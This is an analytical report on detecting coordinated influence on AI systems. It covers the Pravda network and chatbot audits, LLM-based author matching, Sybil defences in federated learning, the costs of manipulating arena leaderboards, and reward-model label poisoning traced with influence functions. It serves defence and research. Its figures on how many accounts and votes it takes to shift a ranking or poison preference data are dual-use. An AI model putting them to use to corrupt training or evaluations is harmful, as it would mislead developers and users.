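Page code and server records can connect sites that don't link to each other. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, used them to map a group of pro-Russian news sites now usually called the Pravda network. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes an investigation that began with one site aimed at France and reached 193 sites in three stages:

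1. Five sites aimed at Western countries had similar names, the same IP address, the same page structure and the same outgoing links. Four of them had the same registration date.
2. Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, had the same icon as the first five and nearly the same layout. Their source code contained the string "ZOV", and their servers were in the same range of addresses.
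3. The IP addresses led VIGINUM to 147 older sites about Russian and Ukrainian towns, with a shared layout and similar sections and links.

Some of these clues are much stronger than others. All the sites in the first two groups used one hosting company, but so do many unrelated sites. If a corpus contains 10 million sites and a million of them use that company, the weighting formula from ad fraud detection, ln(N/k), gives the shared host a weight of 2.3 and an icon found on only 46 sites a weight of 12.3. The evidence is weakest for the 147 older sites, where VIGINUM relied more on appearance.

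A corpus builder could repeat most of this work automatically, but only with the raw pages, because plain-text extraction removes the icons, layout and source code. IP addresses may help less. VIGINUM found the French site's real server by trying all 255 addresses in a range, so an ordinary crawler would presumably have recorded an intermediary's address.

Part two of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) names a company behind the sites, the Crimea-based web developer TigerWeb. Archived copies of some older sites carried TigerWeb's logo or its head's email address. The logo later disappeared, so corpus builders have good reason to keep old crawls.

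TigerWeb also built sites for restaurants, sports clubs and medical companies, and put its logo on those too. A detector that grouped sites by that logo would have added these customers' sites to the propaganda network. VIGINUM thinks TigerWeb may have been working for someone else, but doesn't know who.

According to domain records, 25 of the sites were registered on one day in December 2013, at intervals of less than three minutes, and 30 more were registered within a few minutes on a day in November 2018. People register well over 100,000 domains a day, so timing is of little use for searching the whole web. It is much better evidence once matching names or layouts have narrowed the search.

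Sites may also share the code of an advertising or visitor-statistics account. In 2015 the researcher Lawrence Alexander connected a group of pro-Kremlin sites through their Google Analytics codes. Such a code is rare enough to be strong evidence of a common operator, but an agency may use one account for many clients, and someone who copies a page template may copy the code with it.

### Publishing at the same time

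The five Western Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, an average of over 300 per site per day. Software copied all of them from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translating where necessary. Over the period VIGINUM studied, the network's French Telegram channel posted at all hours, though less often at night.

High volume and night-time activity show only that a site is automated. A stronger test for coordination would look for sites that repeatedly publish the same material at the same time. MinHash would miss the overlap between the French and German sites because they share almost no phrases. But VIGINUM noted that the French site listed its source under each article. If other sites do the same, a detector could apply SynchroTrap's rule, which matched Facebook accounts that acted on the same object at about the same time. Here the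 object would be the original Telegram post, so sites could be matched even if they translated it into different languages.

Large news agencies would make poor objects, because hundreds of honest sites report their stories within minutes. A Telegram channel with a few hundred subscribers would be much better, and the French site relied on at least one such channel. Nobody appears to have tested this on a training corpus.

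### Recognising the author

These links would not expose an operator who publishes on other people's sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls one such Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The outlets had their own owners, servers and editors, so only the writing and the invented names could connect the articles.

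Traditional author identification counts features such as common words and sentence structures. Researchers have usually tested it on small groups of authors, such as the groups of around 100 in one long-running series of competitions. Language models have made much larger searches possible. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match accounts belonging to the same person. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and a search found the most similar summaries. A stronger model then judged the best candidates and gave a confidence score.

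| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| One Reddit user, before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | Up to 68% | About a third |
| One Reddit user in two sets of film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An older method had identified people from their Netflix ratings, but an adaptation of it found almost nobody in the first two tasks. The 45% may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper's separate test of pool sizes gives 33% at the same precision and number of candidates.

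These results are weaker evidence about recognising style than they seem, because the method relies mainly on what people reveal, such as their job, city and interests. In the film task, where the model saw only film reviews, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more films in both. A news article usually reveals little about its author, and an operator can give each invented journalist a different biography. The Iranian operators also had ChatGPT improve their articles, which probably made their style less distinctive and more like that of honest writers who use ChatGPT.

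False matches are a bigger problem in a corpus, where most authors have no second identity to find. Lermen and colleagues express precision as

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR),

where π is the share of authors who have a second identity among the candidates. TPR is the share of those authors whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of authors without a second identity whom it matches to someone anyway.

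The paper reports 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one author in 10,000 has a match. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the authors who have no match. The experiment included only 5,000 such authors, which is far too few to establish so low an error rate. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%.

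A developer could still use the method to compare authors whom other evidence already connects. Seven invented journalists form 21 pairs, so even a detector with low recall has several chances to find a link. False matches would also do less harm, since an investigator could check each one. The same technique can expose dissidents and whistleblowers, so the developer should compare the texts with each other and not try to learn the authors' real names.

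An odd word can also reveal where a text came from. OpenAI found a supposed think tank whose text called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "svetofor", a word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Someone had probably machine-translated the text from a Slavic language. The word is good evidence of the original language but weak evidence of who wrote the text, because many people translate their work for legitimate reasons.

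### The dispute over chatbots and the Pravda network

Few people read the Pravda sites. The five Western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to VIGINUM. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that the network was trying to influence chatbots instead of human readers, a tactic called "LLM grooming". According to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of responses. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, The Decoder reports. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had raised a similar concern a month earlier.

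A small audience is weak evidence that chatbots were the target. The oldest sites date from 2013, long before chatbots mattered. An operator could also keep publishing for a sponsor who pays for articles without checking whether anyone reads them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two cities, repeating the process four times, for a total of 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

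The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot's search finds only poor sources. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories or NewsGuard's prompts, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. This pattern supports their explanation, but 13 questions is a small sample, even with repetition.

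A data void explains why a search returns a bad source, but someone may have put the source there to exploit the void. VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site didn't appear among the first Google results for "France Ukraine" but came top for a precise query about a Palestinian trade union leader. An operator would face the least competition on precise queries like that one. Lawfare treats accidental exposure and deliberate seeding as separate problems, but the same page can be involved in both.

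Gemini produced 14 of the 21 responses that supported false claims, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so most of the false answers didn't cite the network. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with a misleading question, but the study's data can't show which.

### Newer measurements

Later audits looked at Russian sources more broadly. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and reports that almost a fifth of responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises. About one answer in six supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and another 31% used its narratives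 without naming the source.

The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) in October 2026. GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true, rather than only repeating it, in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all the answers.

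*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), published on 17 November 2026, is the newest and largest measurement. It analysed 18,263 responses from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Openly Russian state media and institutions dominated these citations, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them.

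This is strong evidence that the Pravda network was a minor source for ordinary election questions. It doesn't contradict GDI's result, because GDI chose questions on which reliable sources were missing. But it limits the data-void explanation, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources, partly because exposure didn't rise before the election, whereas they would expect a coordinated campaign to increase it. An assistant that searches in Russian will find a lot of Russian state media even if nobody has tried to manipulate the assistant.

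### Training or search?

These audits mostly tested chatbots that could search the web, so they can't show whether the Pravda network changed what any model learned. A chatbot can repeat a claim because a search just found it or because it was in the training text, and only the second case involves a training signal.

Dates sometimes show whether a claim came from retrieval or training. In one of GDI's examples, Claude answered a question about a Ukrainian village by quoting Russian reports from 19 July 2026 and said which reports it had found, so it had clearly retrieved them. For older claims, a researcher could turn search off, but a wrong answer still wouldn't prove that the network's text was responsible, because the model might accept almost any confident statement about an obscure village.

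A better test would compare false claims that the network published before the model's training data ended with similar ones that nobody published. If the model accepted 20% of both, the network probably had little effect. With 400 claims in each group, if the model accepted 30% of the published claims and 20% of the others, the gap would be more than three standard errors. The researcher would also have to exclude claims that Russian state media had carried, since the Pravda sites copy much of their material from those outlets.

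An easier first step for a developer is to count how many pages in its corpus come from the 193 known sites. It could then remove them and, if there were many, train one small model with them and one without.

Blocking sites may not be enough, because the same claims often appear elsewhere. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The list cut the number of answers with such sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim didn't clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). There were too few answers to rule out a benefit, but the result is also what one would expect if other sites had carried the same reports. In that case, a developer would have to trace copies of each claim as well as block sites.

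### Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations

Claims can also reach a corpus through a site that developers trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles often cite Pravda sites. VIGINUM describes how one user added two Pravda links to a French article about the Red Sea the day after the article was created. These links could also mislead TrustRank, because a trusted set that included Wikipedia would pass some of its trust to the network.

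Wikipedia has a system for finding sockpuppets, its term for multiple accounts secretly used by one person. Every edit is public, along with its time and the name of the account. An editor who suspects a connection opens a case and lists specific edits as evidence, such as two accounts restoring the same unusual sentence. One of a small group of trusted volunteers can then compare the accounts' IP addresses and browser details, which Wikipedia keeps for about 90 days, but only if the evidence is good enough. Administrators decide whether to block the accounts, and the case stays in a public archive.

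In 2015 this kind of work exposed Orangemoody, a group of 381 accounts that wrote promotional articles for money. Editors blocked the accounts and deleted 210 articles. The case shows that volunteers can uncover a large operation by combining public edits with private technical records, but it doesn't show how many such operations they miss.

AI developers can use the archives to test a detector, but the archives include only operators who were caught, often because their accounts behaved alike. A detector trained on these examples would learn to find similar operators and could do much worse on careful ones. The archives also name the blocked accounts, so a developer could check whether any of their text remains in its copy of Wikipedia. Using versions of articles that are a few weeks old would give editors time to remove bad edits first.

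The approach would be hard to extend to the rest of the web. Most sites don't publish their editing history, and a corpus builder can't ask a volunteer to compare the IP addresses of authors on two unrelated sites. Slow human review could still be useful for the few groups that automated methods flag.

### What AI developers disclose

No major AI developer appears to have published a check for coordinated sources in its pretraining corpus. The Anthropic and OpenAI training summaries mentioned earlier list broad sources such as Common Crawl. InternetUA reports that OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns. These efforts could include such a check, but the cases OpenAI has published concern people who used ChatGPT to run their campaigns.

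Developers could use those cases to clean a corpus. OpenAI knew the seven false names in the Iranian campaign and had found nearly 100 of their articles, so it could search its own data for both. It didn't publicly identify the publications, which makes it harder for other developers to do the same. Material from the Russian campaign in the same report would be harder to remove. The campaign's fake research centre hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their original research. A detector that judged each text by its style or accuracy would probably not flag it.

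## Spotting and capping a group by its effect on the result

Accounts can work together without sharing devices, wording or habits, but their operator gains nothing unless their contributions push the model or the ranking in the operator's favour. A developer can therefore measure how a group's contributions change the result, or limit how much any account can change it, without knowing who runs the accounts.

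### Updates that point the same way

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning. In this kind of training, people's devices keep their data private and send a server only "updates", the changes their data would make to a shared model.

A few Sybils can do a lot of damage in such a system. In one experiment, ten honest participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, each using images of a different digit. When one Sybil joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s, the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. With two Sybils, it misread 96%.

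FoolsGold adds up each participant's updates over time and compares the directions of the totals:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are two participants' total updates, written as lists of numbers. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Each participant's weight depends on its similarity to its closest match. At the paper's standard setting, a participant gets no weight if this similarity is above about 0.62 and full weight if it is below about 0.38, provided at least one participant resembles nobody else.

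In the largest test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest participants, and FoolsGold prevented the attack. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other account was sending similar updates. Sybils can also make their updates less alike, but this weakens the attack. In one such case, an operator would have needed at least ten Sybils for each honest opponent, instead of just over one.

A developer who holds all the data could use the same idea by computing the update that each annotator's labels would produce. But honest annotators who label similar questions also push the model in similar directions. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) warns that FoolsGold tends to penalise honest participants with similar data, which can substantially reduce a model's performance. Fung and colleagues tested participants with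 overlapping data and found that the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much honest data FoolsGold ignored.

The formula can fail badly in such cases. Suppose ten honest annotators have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while an attacker's closest match is 0.2. FoolsGold then gives the attacker full weight and the honest annotators none. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) suggests a similar explanation for an experiment in which FoolsGold made a lone attacker more successful and the model less accurate. According to *FedSecurity* (2023), defences of this kind can reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker.

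One possible remedy is to subtract the average update before comparing annotators, so that only unusual directions count. This is similar to looking for shared mistakes instead of shared correct answers, but someone would need to test it on preference data.

The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of participants, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. That is manageable for a small workforce, but the 90,051 users in Chatbot Arena's early data form about 4 billion pairs.

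The direction of a participant's update is only a rough guide to its effect on the model. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) compared several ways of weighting participants. A method based on direction gave some malicious participants large weights and many honest ones almost none. Leave-one-out scoring, which compares the model's performance with and without each participant, separated the two groups much better.

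Leave-one-out scoring can miss groups, though. In the digit experiment, two Sybils already caused 96% of 1s to be misread, so a third could add at most 4 percentage points. Removing any one of the three would therefore change little, and each would look nearly harmless. A developer has to remove the whole group at once to measure its effect.

### Removing a group from a ranking

An arena can easily measure a group's effect by deleting its votes and refitting the scores. Suppose shared devices link forty accounts that cast 400 votes in battles involving model A. Honest voters would have given A about 200 wins, but these accounts gave it 260. If A has won half of its 50,000 battles, every 72 extra wins raise its score by about one point, so the group's 60 extra wins raised it by about 0.8 points.

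An excess of 60 wins in 400 votes is six standard deviations, so the group almost certainly favours A. But even in an arena where the top 50 models span only 50 points, the group has probably moved A by less than one place. An arena with many suspicious groups could use this calculation to decide which to investigate first. As with pooled votes, the result is meaningful only if the arena chose the group without looking at how it voted.

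Refitting the ranking for every possible change would be slow, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues estimate the effects. Their May 2026 framework gives each vote an influence score:

influence = −s · H⁻¹ · g

Here g describes how the vote affects the models' scores, and H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the other votes constrain those scores. The term s selects the outcome of interest, such as the gap between two models. The sum of the influences of a group's votes estimates the group's effect. The framework covers adding, removing and reversing votes, and removing a model along with all its battles. It can measure the effect on the top places, the overall order or the uncertainty of the scores.

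Reversing three of 57,477 votes changed the leader in one Chatbot Arena dataset. Changing the leader by removing votes took five removals, compared with the two that Huang and colleagues had found.

Rankings were harder to change when the test accounted for uncertainty. In the same dataset, removing two votes changed which models were in the top 22, but it took 19 removals to put the newcomer's 95% confidence interval entirely above its rival's. Across datasets, this stricter condition required about 13 times as many changes on average. An arena that declares one model better only when the intervals don't overlap would therefore be harder to manipulate, although 19 votes is still very few.

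A large effect doesn't show that anyone cheated. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from that dataset, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. They suggest that an arena with a fragile result should collect more votes, delay its update or report the result more cautiously, without assuming that the votes are invalid.

### Tracing a language model's behaviour

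An arena fits a few hundred scores, but a language model has billions of parameters, and retraining it without each suspected group would take far too much compute. Retraining a small reward model this way is more realistic. With 143 annotators, a developer could retrain it once without each person, but leaving out every possible pair would take 10,153 runs.

Influence functions avoid the retraining. They use essentially the same formula as the arena framework, but here g describes how one training example pushes the model's parameters, and s describes which parameter changes would affect a particular answer. The calculation is still demanding because each example needs its own g, which can have as many entries as there are parameters being trained.

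In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to preference data. They compressed each example's g from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so 15,000 examples took up about 4 gigabytes instead of 2.4 terabytes. They then reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour more flattering ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Influence scores were better at detecting the altered labels than GPT-4o and several standard outlier detectors.

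The method looks for labels that make the reward model worse on a trusted set of examples. The set for flattery had 171 examples, few enough for a developer to collect easily. But a set about flattery might not reveal an operator promoting a company, so the developer needs some idea of what to look for.

In the unaltered data, human annotators agreed that 47 of 100 flagged labels were wrong. That is too few to justify deleting every flagged label, but a developer could add up the scores for each annotator or linked group and investigate those with the worst scores. Unconnected annotators who all like long answers would also get bad scores.

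The computation required has fallen further since then. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter model across 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Their method stores a compressed form of each example's g, so later searches don't have to recompute it. In a test with a much smaller model, 1,000 searches of 233,000 examples took 7 seconds, compared with 211 seconds for an earlier method.

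Other recent methods reduce the work in different ways:

- *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does the expensive calculations in advance, so tracing an answer takes little more than running the model twice.
- *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to imitate the influence rankings of a larger one.
- *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model towards and away from an answer, then looks for the training examples whose fit changes most.

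The compute required is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out tracing for preference data. Anthropic HH, for example, is much smaller than the collection that Li and colleagues searched. A pretraining corpus of 10 billion pages would be about 2,600 times larger than that collection. Accuracy is also a concern, since *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

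Suppose a chatbot starts recommending one company, and its developer traces this to the 100 most influential preference pairs. If a group of linked accounts supplied 3% of all the pairs, about three of those 100 should be theirs by chance. If 40 are theirs, the developer should retrain once without the group and see whether the recommendations stop. The group might be honest annotators who happened to get most of the questions about that company, so the developer should also compare them with others who answered similar questions. These checks require the developer to have kept a pseudonym or group number with each label.

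### Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A developer can limit what each account can do without identifying any group. An arena can compare such limits using the cost formula from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which adds the price of the accounts, the price of the actions and a one-off set-up cost.

The set-up cost, which the paper puts at $440, pays for a tool that recognises the target model. With no defences, one account is enough, so the set-up cost is almost the whole cost.

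In the paper's simulation, raising a model from fifth to first took 206,000 interactions. With a limit of 100 per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts. The table's prices of $1 per account and 0.2 cents per solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) are illustrative assumptions, while the price of $2.20 per new prompt is the paper's own estimate.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Added cost |
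|---|---|---|
| Login only | 1 | $1 |
| Limit of 100 actions, free accounts | 2,060 | $0 |
| Login and limit of 100 actions | 2,060 | $2,060 |
| CAPTCHA for every action | 1 | $412 |
| New prompt for every action | 1 | $453,200 |

Logins and rate limits do little separately, but together they make the cost of an attack the price of one account times the number of accounts needed. The limit also has to avoid restricting honest users. The paper suggests basing it on how active they are, for instance on their median activity, but that limit would restrict up to half of them. A limit of 100 would affect very few, since users in Chatbot Arena's early data averaged fewer than three conversations each.

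Whether $2,060 is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If winning a bet on the ranking brought in $10,000, accounts would have to cost about $4.60 each to wipe out the profit. For a new model that the arena shows more often, the attacker might need only 16,000 interactions, or 160 accounts, and each account would then have to cost about $60. Well-funded operators can certainly get that many accounts, since Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent ones on Claude.

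*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual ways of limiting accounts fall short. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, and people can get virtual phone numbers. Payments exclude people with less money and may not deter someone who expects a large profit. Requiring a login could also change how honest visitors use an arena, because they would no longer feel anonymous.

Crawled web pages have no accounts to limit. A developer could cap the number of pages it takes from each site, but a cap high enough for ordinary sites would hardly restrict someone who needs only 250 pages.

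### Making new raters earn influence

A rate limit treats a new account and one with a long, reliable record alike. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed an alternative for recommendation systems in 2007, called the influence limiter. Each rater starts with a small reputation R, and a rating moves the system's prediction only part of the way:

new prediction = (1 − R) × old prediction + R × prediction using the rating

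The system caps R at 1 in this formula. Once the person receiving the recommendation says whether they liked the item, R rises if the earlier rating made the prediction more accurate and falls if it made the prediction less accurate.

Suppose a new rater has a reputation of 0.01, and their rating would raise the predicted chance that someone likes a film from 50% to 90%. The limiter lets it rise only to 50.4%. If the person likes the film, using the rating in full would have cut the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24. The rater's reputation grows by its current value times that improvement (0.01 × 0.24), to 0.0124. After about 22 such successes, it reaches 1 and the rater has full influence.

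A rater can therefore add no more error than their starting reputation plus the error they have removed. A thousand new accounts that each start with a reputation of 0.01 can add at most 10 units of squared error beyond what they have removed, where one unit is the error from a completely wrong prediction about one item.

DSybil, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2009, also gives new accounts little trust. It increases trust in a voter only if the vote came when more votes were still needed to find a good item, so an operator can't build trust just by endorsing what trusted voters have already recommended. The guarantee holds no matter how many Sybils join over time, but it relies on some honest people voting a lot.

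These methods would suit paid annotators better than arena visitors. If a voter needs 22 good ratings to gain full influence, someone who votes three times will never have much, and the arena would lose most of the information in honest votes. Paid annotators usually have much longer records, so they could easily earn full influence. The developer would still need trusted judgements to compare their ratings with, as it does for golden questions.

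The bound on total error also gives less protection against accounts that rate honestly except on one subject. The total error would stay within the bound, but the few answers affected could be the only ones the operator wanted to change.

### Changing how votes count

An arena can also change its formula so that some kinds of manipulation have less effect. Fleisig and colleagues designed a weighted Bradley–Terry score to counter strategic nomination, in which someone adds copies of models that lose to a favoured model but beat its rivals. A win by the model in rank r gets the weight

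w = (1 − β) + β/r,

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth counts as 0.325. Copies of lower-ranked models therefore do less damage to the rivals they beat.

The researchers tested how far each model could rise if someone added up to ten copies of the most helpful model:

| β | Largest rise by any model | Average of the models' largest rises | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
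|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increases the average. A value of 0.5 looks better unless only the worst case matters, because it lowers both the largest rise and the average and stays closer to the ordinary ranking. An agreement of 0.946 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) means about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap places even when nobody is cheating.

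The weights also distort the scores. Suppose the tenth model wins 45 of 100 battles against the first. Those results alone would put it 35 points behind. With β = 0.75, its 45 wins count as fewer than 15, and the gap grows to about 230 points. An arena that used this method could no longer use score differences to predict how often one model beats another. Fleisig and colleagues leave the method's effect on other kinds of manipulation to future work.

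Strategic prompting needs a different remedy, since it works by adding many sincere votes on prompts that suit one model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would stop a large number of prompts in one language from dominating the ranking, but it could make small groups easier to exploit. If a language with 100 votes counted as much as one with 50,000, an operator would need very few votes to change the smaller language's results. An arena could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of votes before a group counts. Fleisig and colleagues also describe a formula in which each repeated or similar comparison has less effect than the one before, but only as a theoretical proposal.

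### One credential per person

Most of these limits would work better if each person could have only one account. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which prove that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks the person once and gives them a single credential. The person can use a cryptographic proof to open an account on a website under a pseudonym unique to that site. Even if the issuer and several websites worked together, they couldn't link the person's activity.

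With such credentials, the attacker in the earlier example would need 2,060 people instead of 2,060 email addresses. The number falls if an arena accepts several issuers, because each person can get one credential from each issuer. With five issuers, 412 people could hold enough credentials.

The privacy protection also limits detection. If someone voted in an arena and rated answers in a chatbot, neither company could tell from the credential that both contributions came from the same person. The stock market's audit trail, by contrast, gives each customer one number across all brokers. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may be unable to get a credential, that people may speak less freely if they don't trust the system, and that issuers could gain too much power.

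More basically, people can sell the use of their credentials. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular checks that the original holder still has them. This would help against theft, but a willing seller can turn up for the check, and someone paid to vote as instructed doesn't have to hand the credential over. The Facebook groups selling annotation accounts suggest that plenty of people would be willing to sell, so with credentials, an account would cost roughly what its owner charges to cooperate.

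## False alarms, missing ground truth and AI-run accounts

A developer who adopts any of these defences needs to know how many coordinated groups it misses and how many innocent people it flags. Measuring this requires a set of accounts whose real owners are known. Such sets are rare, and most contain only accounts that investigators had already caught.

### Labels from groups already caught

Suppose 100 groups are active on a site, 60 of them careless and 40 careful. A detector finds 57 careless groups and 4 careful ones, so its recall is 61%. If earlier investigations had caught only careless groups, a test on those groups would measure its recall as 95%.

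Labels can also reflect how researchers collected the accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the standard datasets for detecting Twitter bots. On one of the most popular, the best published model was a deep neural network with almost perfect results, but Hays and colleagues reached 98% accuracy by asking a single yes/no question about each account. One question that worked this well relied on how the dataset's creators had collected the human accounts, all of which had tweeted the word "earthquake". Models trained on one dataset did poorly on others, and even models trained on all the datasets but one did poorly on the one left out.

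The same problem may affect newer results. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports a peak accuracy of 98.46% on bots driven by language models, but this is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an operator absent from its training data.

An investigator can roughly estimate the total number of coordinated groups, including undetected ones, by running two unrelated detectors. Suppose a search for shared devices finds 50 groups, an analysis of voting patterns finds 40, and 20 groups are on both lists. The voting analysis then found 40% of the groups identified through devices. If it also found 40% of all groups, there must be about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if careless groups tend to be caught by both detectors, which seems likely.

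### Planting groups in real data

Researchers can test a detector without relying on groups that have already been caught by adding an artificial group to real records and checking whether the detector finds it. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, using scientific conferences, where reviewers bid on the papers they want to review. Many reviewers also submit papers, so a ring of them can bid on each other's work and then recommend accepting it.

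The study used real bids by 596 reviewers at a 2021 AI conference and a partly synthetic dataset of 2,483 reviewers. For each test, the researchers picked k reviewers at random and added bids until the group reached a chosen density:

density = links within the group / (k × (k − 1))

A link means that one member bid on at least one paper by another, so ten reviewers have 90 possible links.

At the real conference, no algorithm found rings of 8 to 12 members, even when every possible link existed and no honest group of that size was as dense. In the second dataset, the algorithms usually failed at 10 to 12 members. For rings of ten with every possible link, the best algorithm's output overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average. Overlap is the number of reviewers in both the output and the true ring, divided by the number in either, so an algorithm that named ten people and got five right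 would score 33%.

FRAUDAR, which looks for dense blocks in review data, did very well at the real conference against rings of 20 or more members who bid on most of each other's papers. It failed completely against rings of 14, even when the members bid on all of each other's papers. Like the 30 accounts in the earlier example, a ring of 14 is probably too small to outscore the honest crowd.

Rings that escaped detection could still influence who reviewed their papers. In a ring of 16 members who made 80% of their possible bids, 54% of the members got another member assigned to one of their papers.

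These results are discouraging for annotation work, where an operator may need only a few accounts. But Jecmen and colleagues deliberately used only bids and authorship, and an annotation company also has answers, login records and payment details.

Planted groups have their own weaknesses as a test:

- They behave as the researcher imagines. Jecmen and colleagues chose members at random, whereas real colluders probably work in the same field and already have honest reasons to bid on each other's papers. This could make them harder to pick out.
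- They measure recall much better than precision. Real data may already contain groups that nobody has found, so an apparent false alarm could be correct.
- A few are not enough. If a detector finds 18 of 20 planted groups, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

Some studies have planted attacks in AI training signals. The arena studies added simulated voters to real votes, and the poisoning studies added bad labels to public preference data. Those public datasets have no device, network or payment records, so only a company with private logs could plant a group of accounts with the records needed to test most of the methods borrowed from ad fraud.

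### Live tests, confessions and seized records

An authorised test on a live system goes further, because it also covers sign-up checks and the staff who handle alerts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that comes close to this. All the major social networks ban bots and covert campaigns, so the experiment ran on a purpose-built site whose users had consented. Four software agents, each controlling 20 bots, had learned through trial and error in simulations to spread opinions while avoiding suspension. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part over five days.

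The participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots. Reports were more reliable when several people agreed, and six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots. Existing AI detectors that had not seen these bots were right about 39% to 56% of the time, and most did about as well as a coin toss. The paper describes scoring all 305 accounts, but a detector that called every account a bot had 51% precision, so about half the accounts actually scored must have been bots, rather than 80 in 305.

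No arena or AI developer appears to have published an authorised test of this kind. An arena could run one fairly safely by secretly marking the test votes and leaving them out of the ranking. The detection staff shouldn't know when the test is happening.

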